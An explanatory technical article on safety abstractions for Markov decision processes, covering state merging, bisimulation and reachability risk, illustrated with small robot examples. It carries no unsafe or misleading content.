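# Safety abstractions for Markov decision processes: merging states while preserving safety labels and reachability probabilities

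## Markov decision processes, labels and safety properties

A safety abstraction is a smaller model of an environment that gives the same accident probabilities as a more detailed one. The detailed model is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions while chance partly determines what happens next. MDPs came out of operations research in the 1950s, and economists, ecologists and roboticists now use them. They are also the usual setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

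A state of a Markov decision process may record the agent's position, its battery charge and every object it has picked up, so the number of states soon reaches the millions. Much of this detail doesn't affect whether an accident happens. A safety abstraction leaves it out by merging states that differ only in ways irrelevant to safety. Engineers can then check the smaller model instead of the original. They can also use it to derive a shield, which limits the agent's choice of actions at run time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) derives a shield from a coarse model of the environment.

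### States, actions and labels

An MDP has a set of states, one of which is the initial state, and a set of enabled actions for each state s. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) illustrates the definition with a robot on a grid of six cells. When the robot tries to move east from one of the cells, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays where it is.

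An even smaller case is a robot beside a ledge. It has two actions, creep and dash, and three possible positions:

| Position now | Action | At the ledge next | On firm ground next | Fallen next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the ledge | creep | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| At the ledge | dash | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| On firm ground | either | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fallen | either | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A coin also lies at the ledge, and the robot picks it up if the robot is still at the ledge after a creep. Each state records the robot's position and whether it has the coin, so there are six states. The robot starts at the ledge without the coin.

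The labelling function L assigns to each state its label, the set of atomic propositions (simple statements such as "unsafe") that hold there. The robot example needs only one proposition. Both fallen states have the label {unsafe}, and the other four have the empty label ∅. The designer of the model chooses the propositions, and a safety specification can refer only to these, so here it cannot refer to the coin, which has no proposition.

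A run of the MDP is a sequence s₀a₀s₁a₁… of states and actions, and its trace is the sequence of labels L(s₀)L(s₁)…. If the robot creeps, stays at the ledge, creeps again and falls, the trace is ∅, ∅, then {unsafe} forever.

The agent chooses actions according to a policy, which gives a probability distribution over the enabled actions for each history so far. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy chooses one action with certainty each time. Once the policy is fixed, no choices are left open, so every property of traces has a definite probability.

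### Safety properties and bad prefixes

In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (2010) define a bad prefix as a finite sequence of labels that no continuation can turn into an acceptable trace. A specification is a safety property if every trace that violates it begins with a bad prefix. Their example is the rule that every message received was previously sent. Once an unsent message has arrived, no later event can undo the violation. "The robot eventually reaches its charger" is not a safety property, because after any finite time the robot may still get there.

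The simplest safety properties are invariants, such as "the robot never falls". Their violation is visible in a single state. Others need memory. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a hot-water tank whose inflow valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. One half of that rule is that the valve, once closed, stays closed for two more steps. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences, where G means "at every step" and X "at the next step", it reads:

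G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))

The sequence open, closed, closed, open is a bad prefix. The last label violates the property only because the valve had closed just two steps earlier.

A deterministic finite automaton can do the remembering. It has finitely many states of its own, reads one label per step and moves to a new state accordingly. For the valve rule it needs five:

| Automaton state | After reading "closed" | After reading "open" |
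|---|---|---|
| Free (initial) | Free | Open |
| Open | Two steps owed | Open |
| Two steps owed | One step owed | Violation |
| One step owed | Free | Violation |
| Violation | Violation | Violation |

The automaton reaches "Violation" exactly when the labels so far form a bad prefix.

Running this automaton alongside the MDP gives a larger MDP, the product, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an MDP state and an automaton state. Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′) if the automaton moves from q to q′ on reading L(s′), and with probability 0 otherwise. In the initial pair, the automaton has already read the first state's label. Every pair whose second part is "Violation" is labelled "unsafe". Because the automaton is deterministic, each run of the original MDP corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability, and the original run violates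 the property exactly when the product run reaches an unsafe pair. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, state the result as an equation between the probability of violating the property and the probability of reaching an unsafe state in the product. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, can therefore consider only how to avoid a set of states and still cover the richer properties.

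The product also gives policies the memory they need. If a valve has only two states, open and closed, a policy based only on the current state cannot distinguish a valve that closed one step ago from one that closed ten steps ago. If the policy gives opening a positive probability when the valve is closed, and closing a positive probability when it is open, it will eventually break the rule with probability 1. On the product, a memoryless policy can wait until the automaton is back in "Free".

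Building the automaton can be the most computationally demanding step. Kupferman and Vardi show that an automaton for all the bad prefixes of an LTL formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. Part of the difficulty is that some prefixes are bad before any violation is visible. In their example, G(p ∨ (Xq ∧ X¬q)), a prefix is bad as soon as p fails, because q cannot be both true and false at the next step, but detecting this requires recognising that Xq ∧ X¬q is unsatisfiable. They therefore also consider automata that detect at least one bad prefix of every violating trace, though not necessarily the earliest. These are much easier to build for the formulas people naturally write. The gain is less certain for an MDP, because such an automaton may be nondeterministic, and making it deterministic for the product can undo some of the gain.

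### Minimal and maximal risk

When safety means avoiding unsafe states, a policy's risk is the probability that it ever reaches one. The minimal and maximal risks of a state are the lowest and highest such probabilities over all policies that start there. These policies may randomise and use the whole history, but Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that memoryless deterministic policies attain both extremes for reaching a set of states.

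For the robot at the ledge both numbers take a line of algebra. A dash has a risk of 0.3. A creep has a 0.1 chance of an immediate fall and a 0.1 chance of leaving the robot at the ledge, where it faces the same choice again. The minimal risk m therefore satisfies

m = min(0.3, 0.1 + 0.1m),

which gives m = 1/9, or about 0.111: the best policy creeps until it is off the ledge. Replacing the minimum by a maximum gives a maximal risk of 0.3, from dashing at once. Other policies lie in between. One that picks creep or dash with equal probability at every step has a risk of about 0.21. Larger models need an iterative method, value iteration, and a way to turn its results into reliable upper bounds.

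A specification sets a threshold p, the largest acceptable probability of a violation, and one may want to certify either of two claims. The first is that every policy is safe, which holds if the maximal risk is at most p. Kwiatkowska and colleagues treat this as the verification problem, and it covers even an agent that behaves as badly as the model allows. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) proves the corresponding reduction for a related class of models, from verifying a safety objective to computing a maximal reachability probability in the product of the model with an automaton for bad prefixes. The second claim is that some policy is safe, which holds if the minimal risk is at most p. This is a synthesis problem, since somebody has to find such a policy and ensure that the agent follows it or another that is as safe.

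At p = 0.2, some policy is safe for the robot, since 0.111 is below the threshold, but not every policy is. A learning agent that tries out dashes would violate the specification, so a shield is useful. At p = 0.3, every policy is safe and the robot needs no supervision. At p = 0.1, no shield can help, because even the most careful behaviour is too dangerous from the robot's starting point. The remedy would have to be a railing or a different starting point.

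### Risk without discounting

Reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards by a factor γ below 1, so a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ times its full value. This is often reasonable for income or speed. But if accidents are discounted in the same way, a late accident counts for less than an early one, and a policy can look safer merely by postponing it.

Discounting can make the risk of a violation look much smaller than it is. Suppose a machine violates its specification with probability 0.01 at every step, whatever it does. Over an unlimited run, its risk of a violation is 1. If the first violation has a cost of 1, discounted with γ = 0.9, the expected cost is 0.01 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 0.092, and the machine would pass a test with a threshold of 0.1. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this when training their safe policy by giving every violating trace the same cost, regardless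 of when the violation occurs.

The undiscounted measure also has drawbacks. It cannot distinguish the machine above from one that fails once in a million steps, since both have risk 1. If some danger never goes away, the specification must also set a time limit ("no violation within the first 10,000 steps"), which makes a step counter part of the state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that when reward is discounted but the safety constraint is not, the best policy that satisfies the constraint may need memory, even if the constraint only concerns avoiding certain states.

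### How models grow

Computing these risks takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can double with each yes/no fact that a state records, and k independent facts multiply it by 2^k. The robot has three positions and, with one coin, six states. With 20 coins that it can collect in any order, there are 3 × 2^20 = 3,145,728 states, which an ordinary computer can still handle. With 40 coins there are about 3.3 trillion, and a table with one eight-byte number for each would take up about 26 terabytes.

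Keeping track of the specification also adds states. Goodall and Belardinelli test their method on the video game Seaquest with the rule that, after picking up a diver, the submarine must surface within 30 steps. Their automaton for this rule has 31 states, so the product can have up to 31 times as many states as the game. A second rule with its own automaton multiplies this maximum by the number of states in that automaton.

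Some of this growth is less necessary than the rest. The specification refers to the deadline, which is why the 31 automaton states are needed, but the coins are included because the reward depends on them. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute their shields on an abstraction because, they observe, parts of the state space are often unimportant for a safety formula. In the water tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues, the heater's energy consumption affects the reward but not the shield, which comes from a game with 602 states.

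Facts that the labels leave out cannot always be omitted from the model. With the transition probabilities above, the robot's coin can be omitted, because the chances of falling are the same with and without it, and three states give the same risks as six. But if the coin is heavy, carrying it might raise the chance of a fall during a creep from 0.1 to 0.2 and lower the chance of reaching firm ground by the same amount. The labels would be unchanged, yet the minimal risk at the ledge would be about 0.22 with the coin and 0.12 without it, and at p = 0.2 only the robot without the coin would have a safe policy. An abstraction therefore needs a criterion for which facts can be omitted without changing any probability of an accident.

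## When two states can be merged

Two states can share an abstract state if later labels do not depend on which of them the agent is in. Checking this directly would require comparing entire futures, so the usual criterion is limited to one step ahead. It consists of three conditions on a map α that assigns each state of the MDP an abstract state. All states with the same abstract state form a block.

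### The conditions and the quotient

Write A(s) for the set of actions enabled in state s, and P(s, a, B) for the total probability of moving from s into block B under action a, which is the sum of P(s, a, t) over all states t in B. The map α is a safety abstraction if any two states s and s′ with α(s) = α(s′) have

- equal labels: L(s) = L(s′);
- equal enabled actions: A(s) = A(s′);
- equal block probabilities: P(s, a, B) = P(s′, a, B) for every action a in A(s) and every block B.

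This is the definition that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, specialised to an ordinary MDP. Their version also covers models with a set of possible distributions for each state and action, and it requires measurability, a technical condition that finite models always meet.

Under the same action, s and s′ must have the same total probability of entering each block, but they may move to different states within it.

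The quotient is the MDP whose states are the abstract states. To find the label and the enabled actions of an abstract state ξ, pick any state s in its block and copy L(s) and A(s). The transition probabilities are

P_α(ξ, a, ξ′) = Σ P(s, a, t), summed over all states t with α(t) = ξ′.

The three conditions guarantee that every choice of s gives the same answer. The quotient's initial state is the abstract state that contains the original initial state.

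In their earlier paper on probabilistic shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe the safety dynamics of an MDP as a quotient containing all the safety-relevant information. They present their shield for a fully known MDP but say the definitions carry over easily when only this quotient is known. An engineer may therefore need far fewer numbers than a full model of the environment contains.

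### A robot with a parcel

A slightly larger robot example than the one with the coin shows the conditions at work. This robot is in a corridor, on a ledge, in a pit or at a dock, and it may hold a parcel, which makes eight states. Both actions, "fast" and "careful", are enabled everywhere, and the robot moves as follows:

| Position now | Action | Corridor next | Ledge next | Pit next | Dock next |
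|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | fast | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Corridor | careful | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Ledge | fast | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ledge | careful | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Pit | either | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dock | either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot starts in the corridor without a parcel. In each step that begins in the corridor, a robot without a parcel picks one up with probability 0.3, independently of where it moves, and never drops it. The only proposition is "unsafe", which holds only in the pit, so the corridor, the ledge and the dock all have the empty label.

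Let α forget the parcel and keep the position. The two states in each block then have the same label and the same enabled actions. Only the corridor needs a calculation for the block probabilities, since the parcel changes hands nowhere else. For "careful" they are:

| Next position | Unladen robot arrives unladen | Unladen robot arrives laden | Total for unladen robot | Total for laden robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
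| Corridor | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dock | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ledge | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For "fast", the unladen robot reaches the dock with probability 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.7 and the ledge with probability 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.3, again the same as for the laden robot. So α is a safety abstraction with four blocks, and the table of movements above is its quotient.

The pick-up probability of 0.3 doesn't appear in the quotient. You can build the abstract model without knowing how often the robot finds a parcel, or even whether finding one is independent of where it moves next, provided that the probabilities of the positions are right. The same four blocks would work for any number of parcels. If the state recorded a parcel's weight as a real number, they would replace infinitely many states. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues allow the original model to be infinite as long as the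 set of abstract states is finite.

### Labels and enabled actions

Without the condition on labels, a single abstract state could stand for all eight states, because both actions are enabled everywhere and each leads back to the only block with probability 1. Merging only the pit and the dock would also be a mistake. Their block probabilities agree, since the robot never leaves either of them, but neither label would be right for the merged block. Labelling it unsafe would give every policy a risk of 1, because the robot eventually ends up in the pit or at the dock, and labelling it safe would give every policy a risk of 0.

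Because of this condition, the abstraction also depends on which propositions the specification mentions. Suppose a designer adds the proposition "laden". Each laden state now has a label that its unladen counterpart lacks, and the positions remain as different as before, so all eight states stay distinct even though the parcel still has no effect on the robot's movements.

Some rules about the parcel don't need all eight states. One example is "the robot never falls into the pit with a parcel". In the product of the MDP with the automaton for this rule, the only unsafe state is a laden robot in the pit. An unladen robot in the pit and a robot at the dock can no longer break the rule, so these three states merge and six blocks remain. Merging after forming the product gives the smaller model here, but that model works only for this rule. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues merge first and then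 combine the quotient with the automaton, which lets them use one quotient for every rule about the same propositions.

The condition on enabled actions matters if the parcel is so bulky that a laden robot on the ledge can only go fast, with a 0.4 chance of falling. If the two ledge states are merged and "careful" is enabled in the merged state, the quotient contains policies that the laden robot can't follow, and the minimal risk for that robot comes out too low. If only "fast" is enabled, the quotient leaves out the unladen robot's better option, and the minimal risk for the unladen robot comes out too high. Many models avoid this problem by enabling every action in every state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this for simplicity in the main part of their paper.

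### A parcel that upsets the robot's balance

In the laden variant of the example, both actions are enabled everywhere again, but a laden robot that moves carefully on the ledge falls with probability 0.3 and returns to the corridor with probability 0.7. All other probabilities are unchanged. The two ledge states still have the same labels and actions, but their block probabilities now differ, because "careful" leads to the pit with probability 0.2 without the parcel and 0.3 with it.

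If the two states were merged, the probability of falling during a careful step would depend on what the robot had done before. A robot that reaches the ledge in its first step is laden with probability 0.3, so it falls with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.23. A robot that reaches the ledge after five steps in the corridor is laden with probability 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.83, so it falls with probability of about 0.28. An MDP must have one fixed probability for each transition from a given state and action, so no compromise, such as 0.25, is correct for both robots.

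Once the two ledge states are in different blocks, the two corridor states must be separated too. Going fast from the corridor, an unladen robot reaches the ledge unladen with probability 0.21 and laden with probability 0.09, while a laden robot reaches it laden with probability 0.3. The parcel does not affect how the robot moves within the corridor, but it matters later, so the corridor states differ in their probabilities of reaching each ledge block. The two pit states can still share a block, and so can the two dock states. The smallest safety abstraction of the laden variant therefore has six blocks.

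The conditions thus apply to the map as a whole, so one can't check a pair of states in isolation. A map that merges fewer states can fail the conditions even when one that merges more satisfies them. In the original example, merging only the two corridor states and leaving the other six separate doesn't give a safety abstraction, because the unladen and the laden robot enter the separate ledge states with different probabilities. The four-block map merges more states and is a safety abstraction.

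### From lumpability to probabilistic bisimulation

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell stated the condition on block probabilities in *Finite Markov Chains* (1960), before it was used for safety. Their version applies to Markov chains, which are MDPs without choices. A chain is lumpable with respect to a partition of its states if any two states in the same block have the same total probability of moving into each block.

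Fixing a memoryless policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, which may be lumpable even if the MDP has no corresponding abstraction. If the robot in the laden variant always goes fast, the parcel never affects its movements, and four blocks are enough. The full MDP needs more, because the robot may also be careful. Comparing policies, or leaving the choice to a learning agent, requires equal block probabilities for every action.

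Computer scientists developed a similar condition while studying concurrent programs. Robin Milner and David Park introduced bisimulation around 1980 to decide when two such programs behave alike. Each program must be able to match every move of the other, and they must still be able to do so after the move. Larsen and Skou (1989) extended the idea to systems with probabilities in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing*. *Revisiting Bisimilarity and its Modal Logic for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Processes* (Bernardo, De Nicola and Loreti, 2013) restates the extended definition, under which an equivalence relation is a probabilistic bisimulation if equivalent states have, for each action, the same probability of moving into each equivalence class.

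If equivalent states must also have equal labels, this matches the definition of a safety abstraction. A map α defines an equivalence relation in which two states are equivalent if they have the same abstract state. Conversely, an equivalence relation defines a map from each state to its class. For a Markov chain, the same translation turns probabilistic bisimulation into lumpability.

Larsen and Skou also defined a logic for telling states apart. It has formulas of the form ⟨a⟩ₚ φ, which are true in a state if action a leads with probability at least p to states where φ is true. They proved that, under a mild restriction on the probabilities, two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas. Bernardo and colleagues report that Desharnais and colleagues later removed the restriction.

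If labels count as basic formulas, a formula can separate laden from unladen states in the laden variant. The formula ⟨careful⟩₀.₃ unsafe is true for a laden robot on the ledge and false for an unladen one, which falls with probability 0.2. The nested formula ⟨fast⟩₀.₃ ⟨careful⟩₀.₃ unsafe separates the corridor states, because a laden robot reaches the laden ledge with probability 0.3 and an unladen one with probability 0.09. In the original example, no formula of any depth separates a laden state from its unladen counterpart.

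In 1994, Roberto Segala and Nancy Lynch studied a wider class of models, in which a state may have several transitions with the same action name and something outside the model decides which one occurs. For two states to be equivalent, each transition from one must be matched by a single transition from the other that gives every equivalence class the same probability. Segala and Lynch also considered combined transitions, which are random mixtures of transitions with the same name.

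Bernardo and colleagues illustrate the difference with two games. One offers a fair coin and two biased coins, which come up heads with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the other offers only the biased coins. If a match must be a single transition, the games are not equivalent, because no coin in the second game matches the fair coin. If combined transitions are allowed, the games are equivalent, because choosing between the biased coins with equal probability gives heads with probability 0.5.

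If heads meant an accident, the minimal and maximal risks would be 0.3 and 0.7 in both games under either definition. Bisimulation can therefore separate states with the same risks. *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* shows that existing bisimulations also separate some states that satisfy exactly the same formulas in PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), a standard language for requirements such as "the probability of a fall within ten steps is at most 0.1". They separate these states because they require the complete distribution of each transition to match.

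Timing is a simpler reason for such separations. Suppose that from one state the robot falls with probability 0.2 in the next step and otherwise reaches the dock, and that a second state always leads to the first. Both have a risk of 0.2, but the three conditions keep them apart because only the first allows a fall in the next step. This distinction is needed only when the specification has a time limit. Mohagheghi and Salehi (2023), in *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation*, call the step-by-step equivalence strong bisimulation and contrast it with weak bisimulation, which disregards silent transitions. They note that strongly bisimilar states satisfy the same PCTL formulas, with or without a limit on the number of steps. The three conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for equal risks, and using them may produce a somewhat larger model than the risk calculation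 needs.

### Equivalences that also preserve reward

Planning researchers developed the same idea, but to find the policy with the highest reward. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an algorithm that refines any starting partition of the states just far enough to build a reduced MDP from it. Givan, Dean and Greig later compared several notions of equivalence and judged stochastic bisimulation the most appropriate, according to *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012). Stochastic bisimulation requires two equivalent states to have, for each action, equal rewards and equal probabilities of moving into each class.

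*A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) treats rewards as observable, and equivalent states must agree on everything observable. On this view, labels and rewards play the same role, and adding either to the observables can split blocks of equivalent states but never merge them.

Suppose that the robot receives a reward of 1 when it arrives at the dock with a parcel. In the corridor, "fast" then has an expected reward of 0.7 for a laden robot and 0.21 for an unladen one. On the ledge, the figures are 0.6 and 0. The laden and unladen states must therefore be separated in both places, so an equivalence that preserves both labels and rewards has six blocks instead of four. Any positive reward would have the same effect. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives a similar example, in which a group of states is equivalent as long as they all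 have the same reward, but any positive reward in one of them, however small, puts that state in a class of its own. The paper concludes that bisimulation is too stringent.

Preserving reward instead of labels would make it impossible to calculate the probability of a fall. The robot earns nothing more once it is in the pit or at the dock, so an equivalence based only on reward merges all four of those states, leaving five blocks. Reward-preserving equivalences merge less than safety abstractions only if they also preserve the safety labels.

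The additional blocks provide a guarantee about reward. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that an optimal policy for a reward-preserving reduced model yields an optimal policy for the original. The four-block robot model can't provide this guarantee, because an agent that sees only the position can't tell whether staying in the corridor to pick up a parcel is worthwhile. The guarantee isn't needed if the agent continues to learn on the full model and only the safety calculation uses the quotient.

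Much of the literature uses costs instead of rewards. *Symblicit algorithms for optimal strategy synthesis in monotonic Markov decision processes* (2014) merges states of a Markov chain if they have the same cost and the same probability of moving to each block. *Cost Preserving Bisimulations for Probabilistic Automata* (2014) credits Givan, Dean and Greig with the idea for MDPs with costs on both states and transitions, and notes that several kinds of cost can be preserved together. Each kind of cost kept in the model may require splitting more blocks.

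### When actions have different names

So far, "careful" in one state has had to match "careful" in the other. This seems too strict in an example from Ravindran and Barto, where an agent moves north, south, east or west on a grid that is symmetric about a diagonal, with the goal in a corner on that diagonal. Going east from a cell on one side has the same effect as going north from its mirror image, since both lead one step closer to the goal. Dean and Givan's method can't reduce this grid because it compares east only with east.

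Ravindran and Barto solve this with MDP homomorphisms. A homomorphism consists of a map f from states to abstract states and, for each state s, a map gₛ that translates the actions enabled in s into abstract actions. It has to satisfy

P′(f(s), gₛ(a), f(s′)) = P(s, a, B), where B is the block of s′, and R′(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a).

Here P′ and R′ are the transition probabilities and expected rewards of the reduced model, and R is the expected rewards of the original. The translation of actions may differ from state to state, so moving east in one cell and moving north in another can become the same abstract action.

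Mohagheghi and Salehi go further and drop the translation. In their definition of probabilistic bisimulation for MDPs, each action a in one state must have some action b in the other with the same probability of moving into each class, and the names of a and b don't matter. They add that names do matter for probabilistic automata, the more general models that Segala and Lynch studied.

Matching actions without their names is enough for calculating minimal and maximal risk. Both are extremes over the available probability distributions, which don't change when an action is renamed. An engineer who only needs to know whether the risk is below the threshold p can therefore use the looser definition and may get a smaller model.

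The looser definition, which ignores action names when matching states, is dangerous if the abstract model also has to tell an agent which action to take. Suppose there is a ledge at each end of the corridor, and a robot can go "left" or "right". On the west ledge, "right" leads to the pit with probability 0.2 and "left" with probability 0.4. On the east ledge, these probabilities are swapped. The looser definition merges the two ledges, and the risks in the merged model are correct. But if the advice "go right", taken from the west ledge, is applied to both, a robot on the east ledge falls with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2.

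One remedy is to keep the translations and use them in reverse, which Ravindran and Barto call lifting a policy. The lifted policy divides each abstract action's probability equally among the original actions that translate to it. In one of their examples, the abstract policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. In an original state where the translation swaps the action names, the lifted policy uses 0.4 and 0.6. In another state, both original actions translate to the only abstract action, so each gets probability 0.5. Lifting requires knowing the original state, since the translation depends on it.

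Sometimes the designer can choose action names that make the states match. If the robot's actions are "towards the drop" and "away from the drop", the two ledges satisfy the original three conditions and merge without any translation. The robot must then be able to tell which side the drop is on, so its controls, rather than the safety model, still need the information about the original state.

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues uses only the abstract state and its own memory to restrict the agent's choice among the original actions. Without access to the original state, it cannot look up how abstract actions translate to original ones there. Their definition of an abstraction and the one used here therefore compare each action only with the action of the same name.

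## Why a reachability result on the abstract model holds for the original

Suppose an engineer has the four-state quotient of the parcel robot and wants to know how likely the real robot, which has eight states, is to fall into the pit. The quotient is enough to answer this. For any safety abstraction α of a finite MDP,

- each state s has the same minimal risk and the same maximal risk as its abstract state α(s);
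- every policy for one model has a counterpart for the other that produces each sequence of labels with the same probability.

A short induction proves the statement about risks. The statement about policies is harder to prove, but it also covers policies between the two extremes and specifications that need memory.

### Equal minimal and maximal risks

Take any function g that assigns a number to each abstract state, and give every original state the number of its block, so that f(s) = g(α(s)). If the agent takes action a in state s, the expected value of f in the next state is

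Σ_t P(s, a, t) f(t) = Σ_ξ P(s, a, B_ξ) g(ξ) = Σ_ξ P_α(α(s), a, ξ) g(ξ),

where B_ξ is the block of the abstract state ξ. The first equality groups the next states by block, which is possible because f is constant on each block. The second is the definition of the quotient. Since the result depends only on α(s), merged states have the same expected next value.

Value iteration repeats this calculation. It starts with v₀, which is 1 on unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. In each later round, unsafe states keep the value 1, and every other state gets

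v_{k+1}(s) = min over a in A(s) of Σ_t P(s, a, t) v_k(t).

Let v_k(s) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state from s within k steps, and let w_k be the corresponding function on the quotient. Then v_k(s) = w_k(α(s)) for every k. This holds for k = 0 because merged states have equal labels. If it holds for some k, then v_k is constant on blocks, so each action has the same expected next value in s as in α(s). The same actions are enabled in both, so the minimum is also the same, and the equality holds for k + 1.

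As k grows, v_k(s) rises towards the minimal risk of s, and w_k(α(s)) rises towards the minimal risk of α(s). The two values are equal in every round, so the minimal risks are equal. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the same result for the maximal risks. Equality in every round also means that results with a time limit, such as the risk of a fall within 20 steps, hold for the original model.

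### The robot's exact risks

Let x be the minimal risk in the corridor and y the minimal risk on the ledge. The dock has risk 0 and the pit has risk 1, so

x = min(0.3y, 0.5x + 0.1y) and y = min(0.4, 0.2 + 0.8x),

where the first option in each case is "fast" and the second "careful". If the robot is careful in both places, then x = 0.2y and y = 0.2 + 0.8x, which gives x = 1/21 (about 0.048) and y = 5/21 (about 0.238). Going fast would be worse in either place, with a risk of about 0.071 from the corridor and 0.4 from the ledge.

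Always going fast maximizes the risk, which is 0.4 on the ledge and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 in the corridor. One careful step before going fast again would lower these risks to 0.296 and 0.10.

The robot starts in the corridor, so at p = 0.1 at least one policy is safe, but not all are. At p = 0.15 every policy is safe, and at p = 0.04 none is. These results hold whether or not the robot carries a parcel, even though parcels don't appear in the calculation.

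### Translating policies between the models

An abstract policy can run unchanged on the original model. At each step, the controller replaces every state in the history with its abstract state and follows the abstract policy's choice for the resulting history. If the current state is s and the choice is a, the next state lies in block B with probability P(s, a, B). This probability is the same for every state s in the current block and equals the quotient's probability. Each sequence of blocks and actions therefore has the same probability in both models, because that probability is the product of the probabilities at each step. The blocks determine the labels, so the traces also have the same probabilities. "Always careful" has a risk of 1/21 on the quotient, so it has the same risk for the real robot.

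The other direction is harder, because a policy for the original may use details that the quotient leaves out. Suppose the robot is always careful in the corridor, but on the ledge it goes fast if it has a parcel and is careful otherwise. An abstract policy cannot depend on the parcel, but it can go fast on the ledge with the right probability.

Let π be any policy for the original and h an abstract history, that is, a sequence of abstract states and actions. Several original histories H may look like h once each state is replaced by its abstract state. The abstract policy σ averages π's choices over them:

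σ(a | h) = Σ_H Pr_π(H) π(a | H) / Σ_H Pr_π(H).

Both sums run over the original histories that look like h, and Pr_π(H) is the probability of H under π. If h has probability 0, any choice will do.

Write Pr_π(h) for the total probability of these original histories. The claim is that h has the same probability under σ on the quotient. This is true for the history that contains only the initial state. Now extend h by an action a and an abstract state ξ′. On the original model,

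Pr_π(h a ξ′) = Σ_H Pr_π(H) π(a | H) P(last(H), a, B_ξ′),

where last(H) is the last state of H. All these last states lie in the same block, so the final factor is the same for every H and can move outside the sum. By the definition of σ, the rest of the sum equals Pr_π(h) σ(a | h), so

Pr_π(h a ξ′) = Pr_π(h) σ(a | h) P_α(last(h), a, ξ′).

The quotient extends h in the same way under σ, so if the two models agree on h, they also agree on every extension of h.

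For the robot that goes fast only with a parcel, the averaged policy has to count consecutive steps that began in the corridor. After k such steps, the probability that the robot arrives on the ledge with a parcel is 1 − 0.7^k, so the averaged policy goes fast with probability 0.3 if k = 1, 0.51 if k = 2 and 0.657 if k = 3. The count restarts if the robot is careful on the ledge and returns to the corridor, because the original policy is careful on the ledge only when the robot has no parcel. Both policies have a risk of 19/297, or about 0.064. The averaged policy needs memory and randomization, even though the original policy is memoryless and deterministic.

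Averaging also explains why "every policy is safe" carries over from the quotient to the original. If some policy for the original exceeded the threshold, however it used the parcel, its averaged counterpart would exceed the threshold on the quotient too.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the same kind of averaging in their paper on robust shielding to remove a shield's memory from a policy. Their proof depends on a similar fact: the distribution of the next state depends on the visible history and the action, but not on the hidden memory.

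The quotient alone may not contain enough information to compute the averaged policy. The probabilities 0.3 and 0.51 come from the chance of picking up a parcel, which the quotient omits. At p = 0.07 the policy above is safe. If the robot always picked up a parcel in its first step, the same policy would have a risk of 0.08 and violate the specification, yet the quotient would be unchanged. For a similar reason, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues need an extra assumption to prove that their shield permits policies about as rewarding as the best safe one. They assume that each abstract history that can occur comes from only one original history.

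### Specifications with memory

Traces have the same probabilities in both models, so the bad prefixes of any safety property over the same labels do too. A policy and its counterpart therefore have the same probability of violating the property.

The result also holds for the product with an automaton. The automaton reads only labels, and all states in a block have the same label, so it moves to the same state whichever member of the block comes next. The map that sends (s, q) to (α(s), q) therefore satisfies the merging conditions on the product, which justifies merging states before forming the product.

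Suppose the designer adds the proposition "ledge" and requires the robot never to fall and never to step onto the ledge twice. The automaton for this rule has three states, for no visit yet, one visit and a violation. Once the robot has visited the ledge and returned, its minimal risk of a violation is 0.2, which it achieves by being careful in the corridor. On its first visit to the ledge, the minimal risk is therefore min(0.4, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.36, and at the start it is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. The minimal risk is the same in the original model. The automaton's product with the original model has up to 24 states, and its product with the quotient has up to 12.

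### Stopping value iteration early

For larger models, engineers need an algorithm to solve the equations. Linear programming solves them exactly in polynomial time, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe it as inefficient in practice, and most tools use value iteration.

Starting from zero, value iteration gives the corridor the values 0, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.0366 in its first four rounds. All are below the true minimal risk of 1/21 because they leave out falls that happen later. Tools usually stop when a round changes the values by less than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, this happens in the fourth round, when the error is still about 0.011. At p = 0.04, an engineer who trusted the value 0.0366 would wrongly conclude that a safe policy exists.

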